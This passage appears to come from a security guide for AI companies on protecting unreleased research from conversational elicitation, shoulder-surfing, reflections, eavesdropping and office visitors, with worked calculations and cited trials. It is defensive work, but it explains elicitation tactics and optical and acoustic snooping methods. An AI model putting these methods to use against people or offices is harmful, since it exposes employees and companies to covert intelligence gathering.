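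The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defence contractors, describes four common techniques in *Elicitation* (2025). Collectors ask people casual questions in places such as coffee shops, sometimes repeatedly. They also send surveys or requests for an expert opinion, propose a joint paper on the target's speciality, and use flattery, including through dating services. The SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), a sheet for university researchers, lists the same four, so the advice is not only for people with military secrets. AI researchers may be easier to approach than most because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, AI systems are so complex that almost anyone has a plausible reason to ask for technical detail.

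Experiments suggest that people find skilled elicitation hard to recognise. Pär Anders Granhag of the University of Gothenburg studied the Scharff technique, named after Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War who relied on friendly conversation. *Masterclass in Eliciting Intelligence Information*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, summarises a comparison of officers with and without training in the technique. The trained officers obtained more information while asking far fewer questions, and half of them asked no explicit question at all. Their interviewees thought them much less eager for information, had more trouble working out what they were after, and were more willing to meet them again.

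Someone being interviewed by an officer presumably knows that the officer wants information, which ought to make them more careful than a party guest. On the other hand, the officer has their full attention, while a collector at a party competes with the music and the other guests. The findings also concern how people judged the interviewer. Someone can misread an interviewer's aim and still remember every fact they disclosed, so the findings don't establish whether people notice how much they have revealed. That matters to a company because employees can't report a disclosure they are unaware of.

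Advice to watch for probing questions fails against someone who asks none. Such a person can say something slightly wrong about a researcher's field and wait to be corrected. Researchers who have already decided which subjects they won't discuss don't need to work out who is trying to get information from them.

Some invented numbers show why detection is a poor main defence. Suppose a company's researchers have 20,000 conversations about work with outsiders in a year, and 20 of them are deliberate elicitation. Training teaches staff to recognise half of the real attempts, while they wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent conversations:

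- Real attempts that staff notice: 20 × 0.5 = 10
- False alarms: 19,980 × 0.02 ≈ 400

Only about one in 41 suspicions would be correct, and ten of the 20 attempts would go unnoticed. A rule about which subjects staff can discuss protects against all 20 attempts if they follow it, and it doesn't require them to suspect their friends.

### Four harmless answers

Suppose Hannah, a researcher at an AI company, goes to a friend's birthday party, where the host introduces her to Rob and mentions her employer. Rob says he works for a small data firm. Hannah doesn't know that he is gathering information for a competitor, which has listed 24 research directions her team might be pursuing and has no idea which is right. Over ten minutes he makes four remarks, and she replies to each with something she considers harmless.

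| What Rob brings up | What Hannah mentions | What the competitor infers | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| His team never has enough chips | Her team has plenty, but keeps running out of storage | The method saves a lot of data between uses | 8 |
| Nobody seems to be hiring | Two people have just joined her team from a video-recommendation company | The work adapts a system to individual users | 3 |
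| Researchers are lucky never to meet lawyers | She has a meeting about customer contracts every week | The model learns from customers' own data | 1 |
| He is looking forward to a holiday in November | Her manager has cancelled leave until December | A launch is close, so the method probably works | 1, with a date |

The competitor can now guess that Hannah's company has found a way for a model to keep learning from each customer separately, and that it will launch before December. Hannah has said nothing about algorithms and probably doesn't think she has broken her confidentiality agreement. The competitor still lacks the method, but as with the German physicists and graphite, knowing which of several routes works could save it much effort.

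The guess could also be wrong; storage might be short because somebody ordered the wrong disks. A careful collector would check by talking to one of Hannah's colleagues, who might supply what she left out.

Operations security, or OPSEC, is the practice of finding and withholding small facts that together reveal something sensitive. RAND includes it in the training at ISL2. For Hannah, it could mean preparing one answer. When Rob complains about chips, she says everyone she knows complains about machines and asks what his firm does. Her reply is true and friendly, and it gets him talking about himself.

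In the table, the remarks about storage and lawyers each cut the list of directions to a third. Assuming each clue narrows the list independently of the others, about three directions (24 × 1/3 × 1/3) would remain if Hannah had avoided only the subject of hiring. If she had avoided storage as well, eight would remain.

Rob's remark about lawyers is the hardest to handle because he says something false about her working life instead of asking a question, and she wants to correct him. She only needs to agree that it sounds lovely.

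Employees should give the same answer to every guess about their work, for example that they never comment on what their team is doing, even when people guess wrong. If Rob names one research direction after another, and Hannah denies the wrong ones but goes quiet at the right one, her silence confirms it. With 24 possible directions, he would need 12 or 13 guesses on average. She has to give the fixed answer from the first guess, because switching to it after several denials would also confirm the right direction.

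Lying is a poor way for a researcher to avoid questions about confidential work. Invented stories are hard to keep consistent among friends who talk to one another, and a friend who discovers a lie may stop trusting her about other things. Acting mysterious doesn't work well either, because a guest who won't say where she works stands out as someone with a secret worth pursuing. She attracts less attention if she cheerfully says that she works on language models and would rather hear about someone's climbing trip.

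### Preparing for an event and reporting afterwards

Staff need to know what is already public before they can prepare answers. Before a conference, each team needs a page that lists the papers, blog posts and product documentation its members may discuss freely. It should also list the subjects to avoid, including ones that do not sound technical, such as computing budgets, new hires, launch dates, failed experiments, and who has moved to which project. Someone from the team should write the page, because a security officer may not realise that mentioning a storage shortage could reveal something about the team's work.

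Written guidance is easier to read than to use at a reception, so staff should rehearse their replies aloud. In fifteen minutes, a pair can practise responding to an old friend who says "oh, come on", a stranger who makes a mistake the researcher is tempted to correct, and a famous professor the researcher wants to impress. The professor is probably the hardest case, and he may not be seeking confidential information at all.

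The timing of the rehearsal matters too. CREST's *The A to Z of Information Elicitation* mentions a finding that campaigns warning people about callers who try to trick them into giving away information still worked after one week but had no effect after two. Awareness may fade at a different speed for party conversation than for telephone fraud, but if the effect is even roughly similar, an annual security course does nothing for most of the year. A company would do better to shorten the course and hold a rehearsal in the week before each large conference. It can't schedule one before every private party, so new staff should learn a standard answer early and hear their managers use it.

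Conference posters need their own rule because good questions from visitors go beyond the paper, such as whether the authors tried the method on a larger model and what happened. The answer may be more valuable than the poster. Authors can agree beforehand to answer from the published text and to say "that isn't in the paper" about everything else, including experiments they never ran. If they instead said "no" about experiments they hadn't run and declined to answer about those they had, visitors could work out which experiments took place.

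At an event, colleagues should not discuss work where strangers can hear them. This is the easiest leak to prevent because nobody has to risk seeming rude by putting off an outsider. Two people who arrive together can also agree to get each other out of conversations by taking the other to meet somebody. Anyone who plans to drink should decide beforehand which subjects are off limits, because it is harder to judge what is harmless late at night after drinking.

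Afterwards, staff should report odd contacts. DCSA (2021) tells US defence contractors to report any suspicious conversation because elicitation is so hard to recognise, and its rule on attempts to obtain classified information covers people of every nationality. An AI company's rule should also cover every nationality, because the company's staff come from all over the world, and reporting people for their accents insults innocent people and misses collectors who sound local. Useful reports describe behaviour, such as turning up at several events, showing an interest in unpublished details, offering money or asking to move to a private chat.

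People often fail to report even obvious approaches. DCSA cites an experiment by the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, in which only 35% of employees who received an unambiguous approach on LinkedIn reported it. If a collector approaches several employees and each independently has a 35% chance of reporting him, the chance that the company hears about him at least once is 1 − 0.65ⁿ:

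- One employee: 35%
- Three employees: 73%
- Five employees: 88%

Party conversations are usually ambiguous, so employees may report few of them. If they reported 5% of approaches, which is purely an assumption, the company would have only a 23% chance of hearing about a collector who approached five employees. Employees also may not decide independently whether to report. If everyone in an office believes that reports lead to trouble, a collector could speak to all of them without anyone mentioning it.

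OpenAI staff who know Aschenbrenner's account of being warned over his security memo may hesitate to raise a concern. A company can make reporting safer by sending reports to a security contact outside the employee's chain of management. It can also promise in writing not to punish anyone for an honest slip reported promptly, though that promise can't cover someone who sold a secret.

The form should have fields for when and where the conversation took place, what name the person gave, what he brought up, and what the employee told him. The last field is the most valuable and the most embarrassing to fill in. If Hannah realises on Monday what she said on Saturday, the company can warn her colleagues about Rob, bring forward an announcement, or decide that the damage is too small to matter. Someone should then tell Hannah what came of her report, because people who never hear back will probably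 not report again.

### Job interviews and online contacts

The best-documented cases of intelligence collection through conversation begin with a job offer. Nextgov's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) describes approaches to US government workers by email and on job platforms, backed by fake websites, staged interviews and plausible offers of payment. Recent federal indictments allege that former military analysts, civilian employees and serving military personnel passed information to people they believed were real employers or clients. An Air Force investigator called such offers "intelligence operations in disguise", according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Foreign intel job scams target current, former DOD employees*.

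None of these targets was an AI researcher, but the method would work on anyone who wants a better job. The cases show that intelligent people with security training will tell a pleasant recruiter more than they should. They don't prove that leaks happen more often through job offers than at parties, because a party conversation leaves none of the emails and payment records that an online approach gives prosecutors.

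Candidates can also leak confidential information in genuine job interviews. A rival's interviewer naturally asks about the hardest problem the candidate has solved, and her best answer is often the insight her employer most wants to protect. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency advises people to deflect such questions or say bluntly what they can't discuss, since a legitimate employer will respect those limits. A candidate can prepare by learning to discuss a published project in depth. If the interviewer keeps pressing for unreleased work, that is evidence of how the company treats confidential information.

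DCSA also recommends that job seekers have their organisation review their résumés. That may work for a government employee with a clearance, but a researcher who wants to join a competitor is unlikely to tell her manager. The company can solve this by writing approved descriptions of its projects that anyone may use in a résumé or interview, and putting them where staff can read them without asking permission. Departing employees will need the same descriptions.

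Interviewers can give away the company's secrets too. If they ask every candidate about one unusual technique, a rejected applicant can tell a competitor that the company is interested in it. Interviewers can draw their questions from published problems instead. When candidates ask what they would be working on, interviewers can describe the job in general terms until the person has accepted it and signed an agreement.

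Before any interview, a candidate can catch the cruder fake recruiters in a few minutes by looking up the company's telephone number independently and asking whether the recruiter works there. Paid surveys and invitations to write a white paper deserve the same check. They are hard to judge because many are real, and a modest fee for an hour of general opinion seems harmless until the client's follow-up questions become specific.

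Elicitation also happens in technical forums and chat groups, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. DCSA adds online games, where someone can build trust over months of playing together before asking about work. Unlike Rob, an online collector can use several names, reread old messages, and ask 50 people one question each so that nobody sees the pattern. He can also wait until someone is unhappy. DCSA warns that reorganisations and departures create grievances and money worries that collectors can exploit, and that complaining in public makes a person more of a target. After a round of dismissals, a company should expect strangers to send friendly messages to its staff more often.

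RAND's ISL2 measures prohibit sending sensitive insights by text message, personal email or unmanaged messaging app. ISL4 extends the prohibition to all mobile messaging services, including those with end-to-end encryption. Such encryption stops anyone between the two phones from reading a message, but it doesn't protect against the recipient, who may be gathering intelligence or may be a real friend who forwards the message. A simpler rule is enough for public forums. Staff may discuss published work but should stay out of any thread that speculates about their employer, because correcting even an absurd rumour suggests that the uncorrected ones might be true.

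### Partners and housemates

Leaks are harder to avoid at home than at a party because a researcher sees the same people every night. If her partner works for a rival, each will overhear the other's calls, notice when the other is under stress, and know which weeks the other worked until midnight. This can reveal information even if both are loyal to their employers. For example, a partner in the same field could guess that a training run had succeeded from two cancelled weekends and a sudden good mood.

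A workable rule for home allows people to talk about how work feels and about their colleagues as people, but not about methods, results or dates. Most couples would ignore a complete ban on discussing work. Once a couple has agreed on the narrower rule, neither partner has to treat a question as a test of trust. Housemates can agree on the same rule when someone moves in, which is less awkward than waiting until someone makes an indiscreet remark.

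At home, headphones keep a caller's voice private, but other people in the room can still hear the researcher's side of the conversation, so sensitive calls need a closed door. A researcher in a shared flat with thin walls may have to take them at the office. Researchers should not leave notes and diagrams on the dining table. If the company wants people to work from home, it could pay for a lockable cabinet, or let those without a private room come in for meetings that need privacy.

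Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that foreign intelligence services have used long romantic relationships to get continuous access to people who know secrets, and that research meetups and a small professional community make targets easier to find. At ISL4, they would require staff with access to the most sensitive insights to disclose every relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion.

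Below that level, a company could invite disclosure without requiring it. An employee whose partner has just joined a competitor could ask to stay out of a particular compartment, or ask for help keeping work private at home. This will only work if disclosure doesn't ruin careers. If the company quietly moves everyone with a partner at a rival to dull projects, people will hide their relationships, and an extortionist could then threaten to expose them. Dating someone at another laboratory is ordinary in a small field, and in nearly all cases it probably has nothing to do with espionage.

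### Between a training course and a ban

RAND's levels leave a wide gap in the rules on conversation until ISL5, which prohibits all discussion of protected insights outside approved secure areas, expressly including personal conversations. At ISL1, staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights. The next two levels add training and the compartment agreements. At ISL4, the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work, and it confines discussion of extremely sensitive insights to soundproof rooms.

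The agreement at ISL1 forbids Hannah from telling Rob about an insight. ISL5 also forbids two colleagues who both know the insight from discussing it on a walk or in a bar. A company at ISL2 or ISL3 has no rule about such conversations. It has a contract that employees probably read once, on their first day, and a training course whose effects may fade within weeks.

A simple, inexpensive rule would cover most of this gap: staff may discuss unreleased work only with people on the list for it, and only where nobody else can hear. The rule allows a call from a closed room at home or a conversation on a walk in an empty park, but not discussions in cafés, trains, taxis, hotel lobbies or at parties. Unlike the ISL5 version, it needs no special building, so a company could adopt it at ISL2, along with the list of public facts and the rehearsals.

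A rule against discussing confidential work outside the office is nearly impossible to enforce. A company can't listen in on its employees' private conversations, and it would lose good people if it tried. The rule will hold only if colleagues remind one another of it and senior staff obey it. If the head of research tells stories about the next model at a reception, people who hear them will conclude that the rule applies only to junior staff.

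Some researchers will object that they learn what other people are doing through informal conversation, and that a laboratory will find it harder to recruit if its staff never say anything interesting. This objection is fair against the ISL5 ban, but weaker against a rule that still allows staff to discuss published work, general opinions about the field and almost all gossip. However, people at other companies might share less with someone who gives nothing in return, and nobody knows how much a laboratory would lose as a result.

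If a single insight needs stronger protection, a company can apply the ISL5 rule to one compartment for a limited time, such as the six weeks before a launch. Even a small hint is valuable to a competitor then, and much less so afterwards. Thirty people can probably manage to discuss one subject only inside one room for six weeks. A permanent ban for a thousand people would be much harder to keep, and people who get used to breaking one rule over lunch may stop taking the others seriously.

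Any rule about conversation needs a written exception for people who believe that their company is doing something dangerous or illegal. RAND puts protected internal reporting at ISL2, the same level as the training. The session that teaches staff to refuse questions should also cover how to report concerns internally, whom they may approach outside the company and what the law protects. Otherwise, they may conclude that they are not allowed to tell anyone about their concerns.

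## Checking windows, screens, whiteboards and sound

If staff may discuss unreleased work only where nobody else can hear, someone needs to find out where that is. Someone also needs to check for sight lines, which are unobstructed lines from a place outsiders can reach to a screen, whiteboard or document. Few people know about the sight lines to their own desks, because they sit facing the other way.

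Two people can check one floor of an office in a day and an evening with little more than a floor plan and a phone.

### Walking the sight lines

The surveyors first mark the desks, meeting rooms and wall displays where staff work with anything on the company's inventory of secrets. Then they list the places from which an outsider might see them:

- the pavement, bus stops and cafés across the street
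- offices, balconies and roof terraces in neighbouring buildings
- other tenants' floors, the stairwell and the lift lobby
- reception, shared kitchens and the corridor to the toilets
- rooms where visitors wait or job candidates have interviews
- the webcam in each meeting room, and any photograph of the office that the company publishes

People easily forget that a webcam shows the wall behind the interviewer, and a candidate may spend a 45-minute video call looking at last week's diagram there. A high floor doesn't rule out observation from outside, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list drones among the ways to watch a building.

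In a company with compartments, colleagues who aren't on a compartment's list also count as outsiders. If the ALPINE team's whiteboard faces the SUMMIT team's desks, Dr. Chen can read the recipe without asking anyone for a summary.

Surveyors can start at the whiteboard, standing with their backs to it and photographing every window, doorway and balcony they can see. Light travels along the same path in both directions, so anyone in those places can see the board. The surveyors then visit only those places and look back at the board.

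Whoever checks the windows needs to look in from the street twice, once on an ordinary working afternoon and once after sunset. In the afternoon, screens are on and people have their papers out, but the windows may reflect so much sky that the rooms look dark. After sunset, with the office lights on, the same rooms are easy to see into. In San Francisco the December sun sets before five, when most researchers are still at their desks.

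At each place, the surveyors photograph what they can read, first as the eye sees it and then at the phone's full zoom. Before they start, they should put up test text, such as invented sentences in several sizes, so that they don't photograph the company's secrets. Even photographs of test text show an outsider where to stand, so the company should restrict access to them. It should also warn the building's management, who could mistake someone photographing an office from a stairwell for a spy.

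### How far away writing is legible

A person with normal eyesight can separate details about one arcminute apart, which is a sixtieth of a degree. A capital E consists of three bars and two gaps, so a reader needs it to span about five arcminutes, or 0.00145 radians, from top to bottom. For such small angles, the greatest reading distance is the height of the letter divided by the angle:

- Whiteboard writing 40 mm high: 0.040 ÷ 0.00145 = about 27 m
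- Screen text 3 mm high, roughly a capital letter in 12-point type: 0.003 ÷ 0.00145 = about 2 m

Someone at a bus stop across a narrow street can read a whiteboard through an office window, but not a laptop. The laptop is more exposed to people standing nearby in the office.

Magnification extends these distances in proportion. Binoculars that magnify ten times make each letter span ten times the angle, so their user can read the whiteboard from about 270 m and the screen from about 20 m. Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening, limits this gain. Two points merge into one if the angle between them is smaller than 1.22λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the front lens. For green light (550 nanometres) and a lens 50 mm wide, the limit is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ radians, about 20 times finer than the eye can resolve. Once the image reaches this limit,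 more magnification only enlarges the blur, and seeing finer detail requires a wider lens. Warm air, an unsteady hand and dirty or tinted glass often degrade the image before diffraction does.

Distance is therefore a poor defence on its own, because a company would have to move its whiteboard ten times further from the street to cancel the effect of those binoculars. If the board faces an inside wall, nobody can read it from the street at any magnification.

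The calculation assumes dark letters on a bright background, seen from straight ahead. From 60 degrees to one side, letters look half as wide, which shortens the distance at which they can be read, and faint marker ink shortens it further. But readers also guess words from their outlines, and an expert may learn something from the shape of a diagram or the slope of a chart without being able to read the labels. The distances are therefore useful for choosing what to test, but not as safety margins.

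### Ranking what the survey finds

Dividing the actual distance by the naked-eye limit gives the magnification an observer would need. At 1 or less, anyone walking past can read the text. Between 1 and about 10, an observer needs binoculars or a phone with a good zoom. Well above 10, the observer has to set up a telescope or long lens.

The table shows what a survey of an imaginary office might find.

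| Where the observer stands | What is in view | Distance | Naked-eye limit | Magnification needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift lobby | Wall display, 20 mm text | 8 m | 14 m | 0.6 |
| Shared kitchen | Laptop, 3 mm text | 1.5 m | 2 m | 0.7 |
| Bus stop | Whiteboard, 40 mm writing | 22 m | 27 m | 0.8 |
| Office across the street | The same whiteboard | 35 m | 27 m | 1.3 |
| Office across the street | Laptop, 3 mm text | 35 m | 2 m | 17 |

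The order of repairs should depend on what each screen shows and how long an outsider can watch it unnoticed, as well as on the number. If the lobby display shows only the lunch menu and the laptop by the kitchen belongs to someone who tunes training runs, the kitchen should come first, especially since another tenant's employee can stand there with a coffee for five minutes without anyone wondering why.

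The office across the street may be a greater risk than the bus stop, although someone there would need a slight zoom to read the whiteboard. A person who works in that office can look at the whiteboard from their desk every day for a year, but people will eventually notice a stranger who spends every afternoon at the bus stop without boarding a bus.

After each repair, someone should go back to the same spot and look again. The company should repeat the survey after every desk move, because a new seating plan creates new sight lines. It should also repeat the survey when a new tenant moves in opposite, and in autumn if the building relies on trees to block the view.

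### The visual hacking trials

The shoulder-surfing figures RAND's team quotes come from trials by the Ponemon Institute, an American data privacy research firm. In *New Study Exposes Visual Hacking Is A Global Problem*, 3M describes the combined results Ponemon published in 2016 from 157 trials at 46 companies in eight countries. In each trial, a security tester wore a valid badge and posed as a temporary office worker. The tester walked around noting whatever was in view, put a stack of documents marked confidential into a briefcase, and photographed a computer screen with a smartphone, all in front of the staff.

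The tester obtained information in 91% of the trials and got the first item within 15 minutes in 49% of them. Nobody stopped the tester in 68% of the trials. An employee alerted a supervisor in only three.

3M paid for the research. It also sells privacy filters, the plastic sheets that make a screen unreadable from the side, and its summary recommends them. The funding doesn't make the results false, but the headline figure relies on a loose definition of success. A trial counted as a success if the tester saw even one item from a long list that included staff directories and ordinary business letters. The researchers classed only 27% of the 613 captured items as sensitive, or about one sensitive item per trial.

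The 2016 totals include 43 earlier trials in the United States, which Ponemon Institute's *3M Visual Hacking Experiment* (2015) describes in more detail. Ponemon invited more than 100 companies, and eight agreed to take part. In most trials a manager introduced the tester to the people at nearby desks, so they had good reason to think the tester belonged there. Only one of the 43 trials took place in a research and development department.

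The five American trials in which the tester found nothing are the most interesting ones for an AI company. Three were the only trials held at a defence and aerospace firm, and the other two were among three held at a research and education organisation. At the remaining six companies, which included banks, an insurer and a car manufacturer, the tester succeeded in all 37 trials. Two organisations are too few to prove much, but the defence firm's record suggests that staff can keep an office free of stray information. An AI laboratory would need a test to find out whether it might resemble the defence firm or the insurer.

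The trials could also underestimate the danger. Anybody can use a stolen password, but a rival's engineer could recognise a new training method on a whiteboard that a tester with no background in AI would miss. In every trial, the tester also had a badge and was welcomed into the office, so the results are evidence about desks and screens inside an office, but not about windows.

Across all eight countries, the tester captured an average of 4.5 items per trial in open-plan offices, compared with 3.2 in offices with walls or high cubicles. The American averages were similar, at 4.4 and 3.0, but they don't fit the reported group sizes. Ponemon reports 15 trials in open layouts and 28 in traditional ones, which would give 15 × 4.4 + 28 × 3.0 = 150 items, while the total elsewhere in the report is 168. Swapping the group sizes gives 28 × 4.4 + 15 × 3.0 = 168, so the averages are probably right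 and the group sizes reversed.

Companies choose their layouts, so the difference might reflect the kind of work people do in open offices rather than the layout itself. The layout probably still has an effect, because anyone who crosses a floor without walls walks past dozens of screens. Whether walls would hinder a research team's collaboration too much is a separate question.

### Reflections and vibrating objects

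Turning a screen away from the window stops anyone outside from reading it directly, but shiny objects nearby may still reflect it. In *Compromising Reflections* (2008), Backes, Dürmuth and Unruh photographed such reflections through telescopes and recovered text from teapots, spectacles, wine glasses and spoons. They read 18-point type from a teapot 10 metres away with equipment costing less than 1,500 dollars, and from 30 metres with a much larger telescope. According to Scientific American's *How Hackers Can Steal Secrets from Reflections*, a reporter who looked through the eyepiece in their laboratory found the letters nearly as clear as on a laptop directly in front of the viewer.

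The researchers ran their tests under favourable conditions. The test image stayed still on the screen during exposures of a second or two, which would have blurred scrolling text. They took most of the pictures indoors, because on cold days the warm air around poorly insulated windows made the image shimmer. Reflections in a person's eye blurred within a tenth of a second. They calculated that, because of diffraction, capturing a screen's full detail from an eye 10 metres away would require a lens or mirror more than three metres wide.

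Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) showed in *The visual microphone* that sound can also be partially recovered from silent high-speed video of everyday objects. Speech moves a light object by about a tenth of a micrometre, far less than one pixel in the video, but software can estimate the movement from tiny changes of colour along the object's edges. In one experiment, the team recovered intelligible speech from video of a crisp packet filmed through soundproof glass from 15 feet (4.6 metres) away, according to MIT News' *Extracting audio from visual information*.

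The camera in that kind of experiment took 2,000 to 6,000 frames a second, because the frame rate has to exceed the frequency of the sound. The researchers could also recover sound with an ordinary camera at 60 frames a second by exploiting a quirk of its sensor, but the result was less clear. It might be enough to tell how many people were speaking and whether they were men or women.

A casual observer can't use these methods, but can read a large whiteboard, photograph a screen beside a glass wall or listen at an open door. Camera sensors have improved since these experiments, so exposure times and frame rates are probably less of an obstacle today, though the limit set by diffraction hasn't changed. A company doesn't have to estimate how likely the telescope and the high-speed camera are, because both need a view into the room and a closed blind blocks them as well as the casual observer's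 view. Soundproof glass without a blind stops only someone listening directly.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI company losing an insight in any of these ways, whether through a telescope or an ordinary glance. The closest public case is the recording device that prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding, but that allegation concerns an insider rather than a sight line. As with party talk, the lack of known cases proves little, but it is a reason to start with the cheap remedies.

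### Testing a room for sound

A wall that blocks the view may still let conversation through. Whether someone outside can understand it depends on how loud the speech is compared with the background noise where they stand. The following figures are typical values that a surveyor would replace with measurements.

- Ordinary speech: 60 decibels in the room, minus 30 for a glass partition and its door, leaves 30 in the corridor.
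- A loud speakerphone: 75 decibels, minus 30, leaves 45.

If ventilation and chatter in the corridor produce 40 decibels of background noise, a passer-by will probably catch little of the ordinary conversation but may follow the speakerphone. At eight in the evening, with the ventilation off and the background noise down to 25 decibels, the ordinary conversation may be audible too. A room can therefore pass a test at noon and fail it after hours, as a window can.

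The practical test needs two people. One sits in the closed room and reads unfamiliar sentences aloud at a normal volume, then plays some through the speakerphone. The other stands outside and writes down what she hears. The sentences should be new to her because people tend to fill in words they expect. She should repeat the test next door, on the floor above, beside any ventilation grille, and on both sides of any partition that stops at a suspended ceiling. If she hears more than an occasional word, the room isn't suitable for discussing unreleased work.

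Several remedies are cheap. The company can seal the gap under the door, limit the volume of the speakerphone or move sensitive meetings to a room in the middle of the building. Soft background noise in the corridor also helps, because it masks sound coming through the wall. None of these measures helps against a microphone inside the room, which requires controlling who and what comes in.

### What the fixes stop and what they cost

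The costs in the table are rough judgments, since prices vary with the building.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning desks and whiteboards | Direct views from known places | Reflections, and new sight lines after a move | Almost nothing |
| Blinds | Every view through that window | Everything, when someone opens them | Low, plus lost daylight |
| Mirrored film | Views by day | Views at night into a lit room | Low to moderate |
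| Frosted film | Most views, day and night | Large writing close to the glass | Low to moderate, plus the view out |
| Partitions | Views across the floor | Views from above, and most speech | Moderate |
| Privacy filters | Views of a screen from the side | A person directly behind the user | Low for each screen |
| Clean desks and wiped boards | Views of material nobody is using | Work in progress | Staff time |
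| Acoustic rooms | Listening from outside | Microphones inside, and views through a glass wall | High |

The obvious first step is to turn the furniture. According to *Optical Time-Domain Eavesdropping Risks of CRT Displays*, many organisations that handle critical information already have rules about which way their screens, keyboards and documents face. The surveyors should also check the new position from inside the office, because a screen turned away from the window may now be visible from the corridor.

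Mirrored film needs more care than any other item in the table because it works only when the outside is brighter than the room. Suppose a film reflects 60% of the light and lets 20% through. The daytime sky has a brightness of 5,000 units, the street at night 1, and a whiteboard under office lights 100.

- By day: reflected sky 0.6 × 5,000 = 3,000, whiteboard 0.2 × 100 = 20
- At night: reflected street 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, whiteboard 0.2 × 100 = 20

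By day the reflection is 150 times brighter than the whiteboard and hides it, but at night the whiteboard is 33 times brighter than the reflection and anyone outside can read it. A company that checked its windows only at noon would wrongly conclude that the film works. Frosted film works at any hour because it scatters light in both directions, but staff lose their view, and large writing right behind the glass may still show through.

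Blinds work only if people close them, and Backes and colleagues expected that most people would be unaware of the risk and might not want to draw the curtains on a nice day. A whiteboard on an inside wall is safer than one opposite a window with a blind, because nobody has to remember to close the blind. If the board can't be moved, the company could fit a blind that closes automatically at sunset, which covers the most exposed hours and still lets in daylight.

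Privacy filters narrow the angle from which a screen is readable. They help at a desk beside a walkway but do little when the walkway is directly behind the user, because a passer-by there sees the screen from the same angle as the user. They probably don't prevent a reflection in the user's glasses either, since the glasses are directly in front of the screen.

The Ponemon trials offer only faint support for filters. Offices that used filters accounted for 10 of the 20 American trials in which the tester captured three items or fewer, and 10 of the 23 in which the tester captured four or more. That was the smallest difference among the five precautions Ponemon compared. Clean-desk policies did a little better, at 14 of 20 against 13 of 23. With only eight companies in the sample, either difference could easily be due to chance.

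A clean-desk rule is still sensible, because half of the items the tester saw in those trials were papers on desks. Screens made up 23% of all items but 53% of the sensitive ones, so the rule should include locking the screen before leaving the desk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a version that covers notebooks, printed pages, whiteboards and photographs of whiteboards.

Whoever booked the room should wipe the whiteboard thoroughly before leaving, since old ink can remain readable under a new drawing. Anyone who wants to keep a diagram should photograph it with a company device that stores the picture with the compartment's other files. A "do not erase" note should carry a name and a date, or the diagram will stay up for months. Teams should also avoid writing on glass walls, because people in the corridor can see the writing in mirror image.

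### Which fixes belong at a lower level

RAND does not include window measures until ISL3, although a pedestrian can easily look in. It also places clean desks at ISL3, and privacy filters and masking noise for windows at ISL4.

Even reading reflections doesn't always take a level 3 budget. The smaller kit from 2008 cost more than the 1,000 dollars RAND gives its weakest attacker, but well under the 10,000 dollars available at level 2. The large telescope cost roughly 27,500 dollars second-hand, which puts it at level 3, where RAND's window measures begin.

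There is still a reasonable argument for RAND's order. Most attackers at the two lowest levels are hackers searching for any badly protected computer, and few will travel to a particular building to look through its windows. For a young company that still lets every employee open every repository, restricting that access is more urgent than installing blinds. A long list of small physical rules may also make staff less patient with the important ones.

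These objections apply to measures that take money or continual effort, but not to a survey that takes two people a day and an evening, or to turning a whiteboard around once. A company at ISL1 could survey its office, move the exposed boards and desks, and require people to wipe boards and lock screens. At ISL2 it could also add blinds or frosted film to the rooms that failed the survey, and privacy filters to the screens at the few desks beside walkways.

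A company can wait until ISL3 or later to remove windows, which RAND lists as an option at that level, and to start random inspections of people's workspaces. Soundproof rooms are expensive enough to leave until ISL4, where RAND puts them. Until then, the company can reserve the windowless meeting room that did best in the listening test for discussing the subjects its compartments cover.

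## Controlling visitors, contractors and recording devices

AI companies let in many people who don't work for them, including job candidates, friends, caterers, cleaners and, from late 2026, outside safety researchers who stay for weeks or months. Even if a meeting room has no windows, a guest walking to lunch can overhear a conversation through the open door.

### From the street to a researcher's desk

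Suppose Rob, the collector from the birthday party, writes to Hannah a week later and she invites him to lunch at her office. The first control is registration. The day before the visit, she records his name, employer and reason for visiting. If one of her colleagues has already reported Rob for asking odd questions, someone can connect the two records.

On the day, Rob goes to a reception desk outside the first locked door. The receptionist compares his identity document with Hannah's registration and gives him a visitor-coloured badge that is printed with the date and opens no doors. The check confirms his identity but not his reason for coming, so a collector who uses his real name will pass it easily.

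Hannah then collects Rob and stays with him. If she has to take a call, a named colleague takes over. Escorting Rob keeps him from wandering through the office, but it also gives him an hour with Hannah, the person he came to question.

Dividing the office into zones provides most of the control over visitors. Reception, interview rooms and a café form an outer zone, general staff areas come next, and the rooms where people work on secret projects are behind a further door. A lunch guest never needs to leave the outer zone, so nobody has to judge whether he is a spy.

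Some visitors, such as a technician repairing a monitor, have to reach a desk. The escort can warn the team five minutes ahead so that people lock their screens and cover the whiteboard. Afterwards, the escort walks the visitor back to reception and hands in the visitor's badge, because a visitor left at the lift could go back to a staff floor alone. Every evening, the receptionist compares the badges with the visitor log, and security staff look for anyone who hasn't signed out.

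AI companies publish little about how they control entry to their own offices. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) gives some idea of what the company considers normal. Suppliers must control entry by badge, biometrics or something equivalent, log and escort all visitors, and run video surveillance and intrusion detection around the clock wherever they keep OpenAI's data. These rules apply to suppliers' premises, so they don't establish what OpenAI does at its own.

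### Why polite people hold the door

Tailgating means following someone through a locked door before it closes. Staff allow it because holding a door is good manners and asking a stranger for his badge feels like an accusation. They are also nearly always right to think the person behind them is harmless. Take an office of 500 people who each come in twice a day, 250 days a year, and suppose that one entry in 20 happens on a colleague's swipe:

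- Entries without a swipe: 500 × 2 × 250 ÷ 20 = 12,500 a year

Employees who rely on suspicion to decide whom to let through a door may miss an intruder, because they will already have had thousands of harmless encounters. A better rule is that everyone swipes their badge every time, including close friends and the chief executive, so that asking someone to swipe doesn't imply suspicion. Staff can say "I'll wait while you badge in" and offer to walk anyone without a badge to reception.

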